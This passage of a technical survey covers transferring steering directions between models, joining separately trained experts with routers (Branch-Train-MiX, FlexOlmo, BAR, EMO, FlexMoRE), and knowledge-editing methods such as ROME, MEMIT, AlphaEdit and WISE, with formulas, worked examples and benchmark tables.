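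Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared steering with probing, which uses a direction only to detect whether a concept is present. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, making 12 comparisons across six ordered pairs of models. For a fair comparison, they scaled each steering vector to change the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although only three of these differences met the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Corresponding directions may therefore detect a concept in two models but affect their output differently, which also limits what a successful stitch can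 prove.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found closer agreement by comparing directions defined by their effect on the output. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. This supports the assumption behind relative representations, that the angles between representations are similar across separately trained models, at least for directions tied to single words.

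The rotation even worked across modalities. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B. When they added it to the activations for a photograph of a dog, Qwen reported an elephant. Neither word was among the 1,446 used to fit the rotation. Joint training on images and captions might explain this result, so they repeated the test with image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Directions transferred both ways there too, including for classes left out of the fitting.

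Transferring a trait vector requires inputs or words that both models can process. Examples of the trait in the target model are needed only to test the transfer, because the transferred vector should be compared with one computed in the target model itself, at strengths where both have the same side effect on unrelated text. A random direction of equal strength is the lower limit. If the transferred vector does no better than that, the map has not transferred the trait.

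## Joining separately trained experts with a router

Steering vectors were easier to combine when the strength of each one depended on the input. A mixture-of-experts model applies the same idea to whole feed-forward modules. A router chooses among the modules for each token, so modules from different training runs don't have to be merged into one set of weights. The main drawback is memory use, because the model has to store every module.

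### The mixture-of-experts layer

An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward part. A mixture-of-experts layer has several, called experts, and a router, which is a matrix with one row rᵢ for each expert. For a token's vector x, the router computes a score rᵢ·x for every expert and selects the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ(x) = e^(rᵢ·x) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ·x)

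where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and both sums run over the selected experts only. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The top two receive the weights 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer skips the other two. All tokens still share the attention parts and the rest of the network.

In the single linear layer from the background section, an update with the vector k affects every input that is not perpendicular to k. By contrast, an unselected expert contributes nothing, so deleting it leaves the layer's output for that token unchanged. Experts can still interfere with each other. A new expert with a high score can displace one that is needed for the token, and selecting a different expert in one layer changes the input to all later layers. Some models also compute the weights over all experts before selecting, so every added expert slightly lowers the weights of the others.

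### From DEMix to Branch-Train-MiX

*DEMix Layers* (2021) gave each text domain its own expert. Developers could mix the experts for unfamiliar text, add new ones, or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain. The method needs every document to be labeled by source, and the experts have to train together because they share the other layers.

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) removed that shared part. They trained a seed model, copied it, and trained each copy on one domain with no communication between the copies. To predict the next token, the system averages the probabilities from the resulting specialists, giving more weight to those that predicted the preceding text well.

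Removing a specialist made the system much worse in that specialist's domain. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. With eight domains, removing the relevant specialist raised average perplexity from 17.2 to 26.6 if the seed model had trained on all eight, and from 19.2 to 32.8 if it had trained only on JavaScript code. Li and colleagues guarantee forgetting only if the seed data did not include the domain. Their method implies a second condition, that no remaining specialist was built from the deleted one, because new specialists can start from a weighted average of existing ones and so can keep its influence.

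In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined separately trained specialists into one mixture-of-experts model. They trained copies of Llama-2 7B on maths, code and Wikipedia, and added the original model as a fourth specialist. They kept the feed-forward parts as separate experts and averaged all other weights, then trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens from all the domains. The combined model averaged 47.9 on their benchmarks, compared with 43.4 for Branch-Train-Merge, which had no joint training stage, and 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

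Freezing the experts during a shorter joint stage left the average score unchanged, so this stage seems mainly to adjust the router and the averaged weights. The router can also go wrong. Without a correction, it almost never selected the code expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore added a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts:

N Σᵢ uᵢ pᵢ

N is the number of experts, uᵢ is expert i's average weight after selection, and pᵢ is its average probability before selection. With four experts, the sum is 1 if they share the work equally and 4 if one expert does all of it. With this loss, the code expert became the most used for both code and maths, so an expert's training data does not reliably predict which tokens it will process in the joint model.

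### FlexOlmo: joining experts without sharing data

The joint stage of Branch-Train-MiX requires everyone's data in one place, which rules it out for hospitals or companies that cannot share theirs. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, designed a model for this situation at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, and several universities. It works as follows:

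1. **Train a public model.** The researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. **Train each expert beside the public one.** Each data owner copies the public feed-forward modules and trains the copies on private data, in a model that also contains the originals. The originals and all the shared layers stay frozen. The owner also trains a router row for the new expert, starting from the average embedding (a vector that summarises a text) of some private documents.
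3. **Stack the router rows.** The joint router consists of the public row and one row from each owner. No joint training is necessary.

The frozen public expert gives all the owners the same reference point, but training never compares one owner's expert with another's. On a legal text, a law expert might score 3 against the public expert's 1, while a news expert scores 4 only because its router row produces larger numbers. Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a negative bias to every private expert's score, so that a private expert ranks above the public one only if its original score is higher by a margin. Owners can also select public documents that resemble their private data, and the developer can use these to tune the joint router.

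The researchers simulated the private owners with separate datasets. The table shows average scores for a version with a public expert and experts for maths, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with joint training on public data only | 40.0 |
| Weighted average of the specialists' weights | 42.2 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
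| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

Most of the gain over the public model came from maths, where the score rose from 8.1 to 50.7, and code, where it rose from 1.0 to 17.3. Without training alongside the frozen expert, the average fell to 38.8. With seven private experts and a wider set of tests, FlexOlmo scored 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the published averages imply about 30% with three private experts and 24% with seven.

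To switch an expert off, the developer deletes its modules and its router row. When Shi and colleagues did this with the news expert, performance fell on news writing and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Deletion also removes the influence of the owner's data, since no other weights were trained on it, as long as the public data contain no copies. The researchers had filtered news out of their public set for this experiment. Router tuning weakens the guarantee slightly, because a classifier trained on the owner's data selects the public documents for tuning, so the remaining router rows may carry a trace of the owner's data. For strict removal, the developer would have to repeat the tuning without the documents selected by that classifier.

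Some of an expert's training data may be recoverable while the expert is in use. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the maths dataset, FlexOlmo reproduced the continuation of 0.7% of them almost word for word. The maths specialist did so for 1.6%, and the public model, which was not trained on the data, for 0.1%. Shi and colleagues recommend training with formal privacy protection if the data are sensitive.

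### BAR: adding skills to a finished model

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text, as in pretraining. Chat models then go through post-training, in which they learn to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to this phase with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), also from Ai2. They started from a finished chat model with seven billion weights and added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety in three stages:

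1. **Train each expert separately.** Each new expert trains beside a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward modules, called the anchor. The maths and code experts go through mid-training (further pretraining on a large body of text from the domain), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. The tool-use and safety experts receive only the fine-tuning.
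2. **Merge the models.** All the experts go into one model. Where training has changed the shared layers, BAR averages the different versions.
3. **Train the router.** The developer freezes everything else and trains the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

The shared layers stay frozen during mid-training, as in FlexOlmo. During fine-tuning, BAR unfreezes the layers that convert tokens into vectors and back, because a new skill may require new tokens, such as the special markers for calling a function in tool use. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 on a function-calling test with these layers unfrozen and 20.3 with them frozen, compared with 19.6 for a model without tool training. During reinforcement learning, BAR unfreezes all the shared layers, including attention. When the researchers kept them frozen, the maths expert's reward did not rise. They think this is because pretraining mostly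 adds knowledge, which feed-forward modules can store, while post-training changes broader behaviour that also depends on attention.

They used 19 benchmarks in seven categories to compare BAR with other ways of adding the same four skills. The overall score is the mean of the seven category averages. The table includes four of the categories.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
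| Original chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 |
| Weight averaging, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 42.6 | 78.5 |
| Weight averaging after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Full retraining, including mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |

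Weight averaging after mid-training produced a nearly useless model, probably because the specialists' weights had diverged too far. BAR could use the same kind of long training because it averages only the shared layers, which change less. Full retraining still performed best, with a large lead in code. It also produced an ordinary model, which takes less compute to run than BAR's five experts.

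BAR's main advantage is that a developer can update one domain at a time. Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, which raised the joint model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. In a separate test, adding reinforcement learning to the maths expert raised the maths score from 43.2 to 56.2. Scores in other categories changed by at most 1.9 points in either test.

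### How independent the experts are

These replacements changed more than one expert. BAR averages the shared layers over the four newly trained models, so replacing the maths expert shifts the average by

(new maths version − old maths version) / 4

Every other expert then receives slightly different inputs. The developer also retrains the router, which can change which experts are chosen for any token. The small changes in other categories are good evidence that these effects were mild in two cases, but the design does not guarantee that they will be. Averaging also keeps only a quarter of the maths expert's changes to attention. This did no visible harm, as maths scored 55.8 with only the maths expert and anchor, and 56.2 in the joint model.

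Chat ability fell more, from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in BAR, although the anchor preserves the original feed-forward modules. Joining the experts was probably not the main cause, because the score had already dropped to between 38.1 and 42.5 when each expert was paired only with the anchor. A frozen module does not preserve a skill if the new module beside it also affects the output. Morrison and colleagues limited the loss by mixing general examples into each expert's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on maths examples alone gave a chat score of 15.7, compared with 40.9 for the mixture.

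BAR also needs most of its experts active at once. With four of the five active for each token, the overall score was 48.2 and the maths score was 55.1. With three, these fell to 36.8 and 19.5. With two, the maths score was 23.4, less than half of what the maths expert and anchor scored as a separate model. The full model contained both, so the joint router was probably selecting the wrong experts.

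Routers have similar trouble in models whose experts trained together. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that standard routers choose well for tokens the model predicts confidently, but poorly for the uncertain tokens that decide hard reasoning problems. Better selections of the same number of experts existed, but training never compared them with the router's choice. Retraining only the last layer's router improved results on competition maths. A developer who suspects misrouting can send tokens directly to the expert meant for their domain. If performance recovers, the problem lies in the router; otherwise, the expert itself or the averaged layers may be at fault.

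It is also possible to compute a router directly, which makes it easier to add and remove experts. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, treat routing as a regression problem, in which the router should predict a token's domain from its vector. The solution for one layer is

W = (Σ XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Σ XᵀY

where the rows of X are token vectors, Y marks the domain of each token, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. Both sums have a separate term for each domain, so the developer can add or subtract a domain and solve again. Fanì and Ersoy average the specialists' other layers and describe the removal of a specialist as exact, since subtracting its weights from the average is exact too.

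However, the averaged layers also produce the token vectors in X. If a developer only subtracts the removed domain's terms, the remaining terms still depend on the old average and therefore on the removed specialist. Exact removal requires recomputing the remaining terms with the new average.

### EMO: modules that form during joint training

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which data each expert will learn from. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead lets the divisions emerge during pretraining. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model also trains its experts jointly, but they tend to specialise in superficial features such as prepositions or definite articles. A single maths problem can then require most of the experts, so a user cannot load just a few of them.

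EMO uses the fact that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. During training, the router averages its probabilities over the whole document and selects a pool of experts. Each token can then use only experts from that pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the finished model works with subsets of experts of different sizes. Load balancing has to cover many documents, because balancing within a few would push the router to use all the experts for each document.

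Wang and colleagues trained EMO and an ordinary mixture of experts on the same trillion tokens. Both models have 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. The complete models performed similarly, though EMO was slightly worse on several tests. For each subject, the researchers kept only the experts that the router used most on a few example questions. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about one percentage point and the ordinary model lost 10. With 12.5%, or 16 experts per layer, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. The researchers also tried to reproduce *ModuleFormer*, the earlier modular design mentioned in the background section, and found that it did no better than an ordinary mixture and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40% of its experts.

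Being able to use a group of experts alone does not mean that a developer can update it alone. In a preliminary test, the researchers took 32 experts per layer out of EMO, fine-tuned them, and put them back. The full model improved, but it did not match the fine-tuned subset on its own, so some of the gain was lost in the presence of the other experts. EMO also lacks FlexOlmo's guarantee about data. All the experts and shared layers train together, so deleting a group does not prove that the influence of any particular document is gone. (Modules built for removing dangerous knowledge need stricter separation during training.)

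### Smaller experts: the Danish project

Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish, used FlexOlmo as the starting point for its architecture. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the hospitals, universities and public bodies that would benefit most from such models often hold data they cannot share. The project wants users to download experts for a few languages and subjects and run them on their own hardware. FlexOlmo's experts are too large for this once many groups contribute.

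*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced most of the experts with low-rank adapters. It took each private expert's task vector relative to the public expert and kept only the strongest r terms of its singular value decomposition. The best rank r differed greatly between subjects. In the best model, the news expert needed rank 1, which cut its weights by 99.96%, while the maths expert needed rank 2,048, which cut them by 31%. Knowledge tests generally needed lower ranks than reasoning tests.

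With four of its seven experts active, this 10.75-billion-weight model scored 47.2, while a 33.27-billion-weight version with full-size experts scored 45.5. The published results for four and seven active experts are identical in five of the six test groups, which looks like a copying error, but the smaller model also scored higher with two active experts, 47.1 against 44.7. Its advantage may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the ranks using one of the six groups. It is still plausible that trimming helps, because it brings each expert closer to the public one, much as shrinking an update repaired some failed merges. The experts came from Ai2's existing FlexOlmo model, so the experiment does not yet test cooperation between Danish institutions on their own data.

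### When a router is worth its memory

In the FlexOlmo design, each full-size expert adds about 4.3 billion weights to a model that starts with 7.3 billion. By that measure, BAR's five-expert model has about 25 billion weights. It must hold all of them in memory and uses most of them for every token. A merged model would have only about seven billion.

The extra memory makes sense if the specialists' weights are too far apart to average, as they were after mid-training. It also makes sense if users are allowed to access different data, or if a data owner might later withdraw permission. A developer can delete a FlexOlmo expert at once, but the specialists in a merged model share every weight, so none has separate weights to delete.

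Frequent updates are another reason to train experts separately. If a developer adds n domains one at a time and retrains on all of them each time, the total is 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 rounds of domain training, compared with n rounds for separate experts. For four domains, that is 10 rounds against 4, and for ten it is 55 against 10. However, training an expert beside an anchor takes somewhat more compute per round, and replacing the anchor means retraining every expert. If the skills will rarely change and the developer has all the data, full retraining is the better choice, because it scored higher than BAR while using a much smaller model.

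A merged model is usually enough when the specialists have stayed close to their base model and nobody needs to switch them off separately. Li and colleagues nearly matched their ensemble by averaging the weights of their largest specialists, with a different weighting for each test domain. The merged model had a perplexity of 13.4, compared with 13.0 for the ensemble and 14.2 for one model trained on everything. A plain average did much worse, with a perplexity of 18.0.

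Specialists can also be easier to merge if their training is less narrow. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that no average of two narrowly trained specialists matched both of them in their own domains. When the specialists were trained on mixtures of the objectives, a wide range of their averages stayed strong in both domains. Each training run then needs data from several domains, which owners of private data may not have. Low-rank experts let these owners keep the modules separate while using much less memory.

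## Editing single facts, and using merging to do it

A new expert makes sense for a whole subject, but a developer may only want to correct one fact, such as who leads a government. Knowledge editing does this with a small update to one or a few weight matrices. The best-known methods are ROME (rank-one model editing), MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which compute the update with a formula instead of ordinary training. All three treat the second matrix of a feed-forward layer (MLP) as a store of keys and values.

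### Finding where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times each. In the first run they recorded all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third they kept the noise but restored one activation vector from the first run, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

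Restoring the vector at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

### The update formulas

ROME edits one of these MLPs. The key k is the vector that enters the second matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over several random texts that end with the subject's name. The value v is the output that makes the model most likely to give the new answer. ROME finds v by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model completes a phrase like "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

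The new matrix W + Δ has to turn k into v and change the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. Let C be the sum of x xᵀ over a sample of the layer's usual inputs x, and let r = v − Wk be the missing part of the output. Minimising the total squared change on the sample, subject to Δk = r, gives ΔC = m kᵀ for some vector m. The condition Δk = r then determines m, and the result is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

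This is the single-layer formula from the background section with C⁻¹k in place of k. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions in which the usual inputs are large.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended this to many facts with MEMIT. Put the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the new values in V₁, and let R = V₁ − WK₁. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the new facts plus the squared change on the old inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔC + (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ = 0, so

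Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

A constant factor in C sets how much the old inputs count. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights). It edits these layers from lowest to highest and recomputes the activations after each edit, because each edit changes the inputs to the layers above.

MEMIT's formula is a special case of RegMean, the merging method that fits one matrix to the outputs of several. MEMIT in effect merges the original layer, with its usual inputs, and a layer that stores only the new facts.

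AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaces the compromise between old and new with a constraint. If K₀ holds the keys to preserve and ΔK₀ = 0, the layer's outputs for those keys cannot change. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero are directions that the preserved keys hardly use. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the projection P = UUᵀ removes everything else from the update. The final formula is

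ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large updates. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats any below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only knowledge that the sample represents.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a layer with two inputs and one output. Its usual input vectors are nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The fact to edit has the key k = (0.6, 0.8), and the edit must raise the output on k by 1.

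The plain formula gives Δ = (0.6, 0.8). For ROME, C⁻¹k is (0.067, 0.8) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 0.68, so Δ = (0.098, 1.176). MEMIT's formula gives (0.040, 0.476). If AlphaEdit protected both inputs, it could not make any edit, because together they span every direction. If its cutoff instead treats the rarer direction as unused, P keeps only the second coordinate, and the update without the penalty on size is (0, 1.25).

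| Method | Change on the edited key | Change on (1, 0) | Change on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 1 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| MEMIT | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

ROME and AlphaEdit protect the common input but disturb the rare one more than the plain formula does. MEMIT disturbs both inputs less but makes only 40% of the edit, because it weighs one new input against ten old ones. Reducing the weight of C would bring MEMIT closer to ROME.

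### What the scores measure

Most studies of editing use two datasets, and they calculate success and locality differently on each:

- **Success** (also called reliability or efficacy): on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, an edit usually counts as successful if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. A model that guesses at random would score about 50%. On ZsRE, a set of questions and answers, the new answer has to be the model's top prediction. Generalisation is the same test on a rephrased question.
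- **Locality** (or specificity): after an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, CounterFact tests whether the model still prefers the correct sport for similar people, such as Kobe Bryant. On ZsRE, researchers often measure accuracy on an unrelated question, whether or not the model knew the answer before.

Locality scores can't be interpreted without the unedited model's score. GPT-J scored 27.0 on ZsRE before any edits and 26.6 after Meng and colleagues had edited 10,000 facts with MEMIT, so the score was low mainly because GPT-J knew few of the answers to begin with, and the edits did hardly any damage. (Edit success was 96.7% and generalisation 89.7%.) *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that an unedited Llama-3 model scored 35.7% on one half of a CounterFact dataset and 0% on the other half under one measure of accuracy, but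 97.6% and 81.2% under another.

Other comparisons do show damage. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B with each method. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% success, against 65.7% for MEMIT. But locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, although its projection is meant to protect existing knowledge. When Ren and colleagues tested single edits, ROME lowered the locality of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 56.7 to 23.4 and raised its portability (how well it infers the consequences of an edit) only from 7.1 to 17.4.

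The success scores have also drawn criticism because many evaluations use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct previous tokens. An early mistake therefore can't affect later tokens, although it would in normal use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that when models wrote their own answers instead, success fell for every method, and most for the weakest ones.

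In an example from *CRANE* (2026), an edit to a model that reasons about images labelled a photograph of the central library of UNAM, in Mexico, as "Brasenose College, Oxford". The model predicted the new answer almost perfectly under teacher forcing. When it wrote freely, it identified the building correctly in its reasoning and rejected the edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edits can also take effect when the question is negated, and concluded that much of the measured success of editing comes from shortcuts that ignore the question's meaning.

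*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) accepts that teacher forcing inflates scores but also criticizes free-generation tests. Most new answers have fewer than five tokens, yet these tests often let a model write up to 512. Exact matching also marks synonyms as wrong. Fixing these problems could narrow the gap between the two kinds of test, but it would not explain why the model in the library example rejected the edit in its reasoning. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure for its own editing method.

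### WISE: merging edits in a side memory

The methods so far write every edit into weights that the model uses for everything else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, put the edits in a copy of one MLP's second matrix, called the side memory, and leave the original matrix W unchanged. For each input, WISE computes

‖(W′ − W) a‖

where W′ is the side memory and a is the vector that enters the matrix. This number is the size of the change that the side memory would make to the layer's output. If it exceeds a threshold, the model uses W′, and otherwise W. The threshold is the smallest value among the edits so far. During editing, an extra loss pushes the number up for edited questions and down for unrelated text.

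WISE uses merging to store many edits. It divides the edits into groups and makes a copy of the side memory for each group. In each copy, a random mask selects the weights that training may change. If each mask selects 20% of the weights, any two masks overlap on about 4% of all weights (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). WISE then merges the copies with TIES, which uses the signs of the weight changes to resolve conflicts where masks overlap.

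The table shows results on ZsRE with LLaMA-2-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. GRACE, another of the methods tested, stores activations for the edited questions and retrieves them when a new question is similar enough.

| Method | Reliability, 10 edits | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Generalisation, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
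| MEMIT, edits made together | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The threshold kept the edits from affecting unrelated questions, but the edits still interfered with each other inside the side memory, where reliability fell from 0.94 to 0.77. A developer can undo all the edits at once by discarding W′. Removing a single edit is harder because it shares a mask with the rest of its group. The developer would have to retrain the group without that edit and repeat the merge.

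Two later methods merge whole sets of edits. *SeqMMR* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merges the models that result from successive batches of edits and adds a router, which reduces forgetting of the earlier batches. *CollabEdit* (Zheng, 2025) merges edits made by several parties so that the result imitates one joint edit. This can work because RK₁ᵀ and K₁K₁ᵀ in MEMIT's formula are both sums with one term per fact, so the parties can add up their sums and compute a single update.

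### Merging a fine-tuned model with its original

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, avoid special formulas. They fine-tune a model on the new facts and then merge it with the original:

θ = θ(base) + (1 − α) · Top_p(θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base))

Top_p keeps the largest p% of the changes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. This is task arithmetic with a single trimmed task vector, so there is no second specialist to interfere with, and the merge only shrinks the update.

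The fine-tuning changes one MLP, in the fifth layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It takes up to six consecutive training steps on each fact, stopping early once the error is small enough, and goes through all the facts five times. On ZsRE, the model learned 99.8% of the new facts with fine-tuning, 14.5% with ROME and 3.1% with MEMIT. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model also scored about 25% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

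Fu and colleagues write that merging restores the general ability lost in fine-tuning. Their figures support this only in part, and they contradict each other. The main results and a second comparison, in which the researchers left out parts of the method one at a time, give different scores for what should be the same models:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned, main results | Merged, main results | Fine-tuned, second comparison | Merged, second comparison |
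|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | – | 99.82 | 96.95 | 99.43 | 96.95 |
| Locality | – | 36.69 | 26.42 | 33.96 | 26.42 |
| C-Eval | 79.57 | 78.97 | 79.35 | 41.60 | 68.42 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 72.60 | 63.57 | 75.18 | 58.84 | 78.07 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 37.94 | 24.42 | 33.03 | 26.57 | 34.25 |

CoQA recovered fully in both sets of results, and LogiQA recovered only partly. The two sets differ on C-Eval, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the main results, fine-tuning did almost no harm, so merging had almost nothing to restore. In the second comparison, fine-tuning lowered the score by 38 points and merging restored 27 of them, leaving the model 11 points below the base.

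The locality figure is also doubtful. Moving the weights back towards the base model should restore its answers to unrelated questions, yet locality on ZsRE fell from 36.7 to 26.4 after merging. It rose on the three other datasets, for example from 31.9 to 41.6 on recent facts from Wikidata. The paper also reports the same five editing scores, to the last digit, for the merged model and for a fine-tuning run with three passes and ten steps per fact. At least one of these entries is probably a copying error, and the 26.4 may not describe a merged model.

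The drawback of merging is clearer. Success fell by about three points on three of the four datasets, but by 15 points, from 99.1 to 84.0, on a set of counterfactual statements. Shrinking an update weakens its intended effect as well as its side effects, and false statements may need a larger update because they have to override what the model already learned.

### When edits accumulate

*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) distinguishes batch editing, which makes many edits in one update, from sequential editing, which makes them one after another. Sequential batch editing makes a series of updates, each containing a batch of edits. The difference matters in practice because facts change at different times, and sequential editing damages the model far more than batch editing does.

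*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that, as edits accumulate, a model usually loses earlier edits and other facts gradually at first, and then fails abruptly. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many edits as those edited with MEMIT. In a test with medical facts, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that accuracy fell to nearly zero after 50 to 100 edits with LoRA fine-tuning, but stayed moderate with AlphaEdit.

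*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows success rates on CounterFact in percent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

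At 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the old and new answers no better than chance. Further edits should not restore lost ones, so GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real. Llama-3-8B also lost most of its general knowledge by 10,000 edits, and its score on a test of whether it refuses the right requests fell sharply after about 5,000.

The edited models produced incoherent text even where their success scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan replaced a text-generation function that they suspected had a bug. The replacement helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two model families with a different internal layout.

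Several studies connect collapse to the weights. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) found that editing deteriorates as the edited matrix grows. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated edits damage the strongest singular directions of the original weights, which general abilities depend on. Protecting those directions helped in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

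Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, instead removed the difference between sequential and batch editing. Their method keeps two running sums over all the edits so far:

A = C + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ

where rᵢ is the difference between the new value and the output of the original layer (they also include coefficients that weight old against new knowledge). The total update is Δ = BA⁻¹, exactly MEMIT's result for all the edits at once. Written as a sequence of steps, the method subtracts from each new r whatever the earlier edits already contribute on the new key. Without this correction, the contributions can pile up. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case growth of the weights is proportional to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, logarithmic if it only protects their keys, and bounded by a constant with their method.

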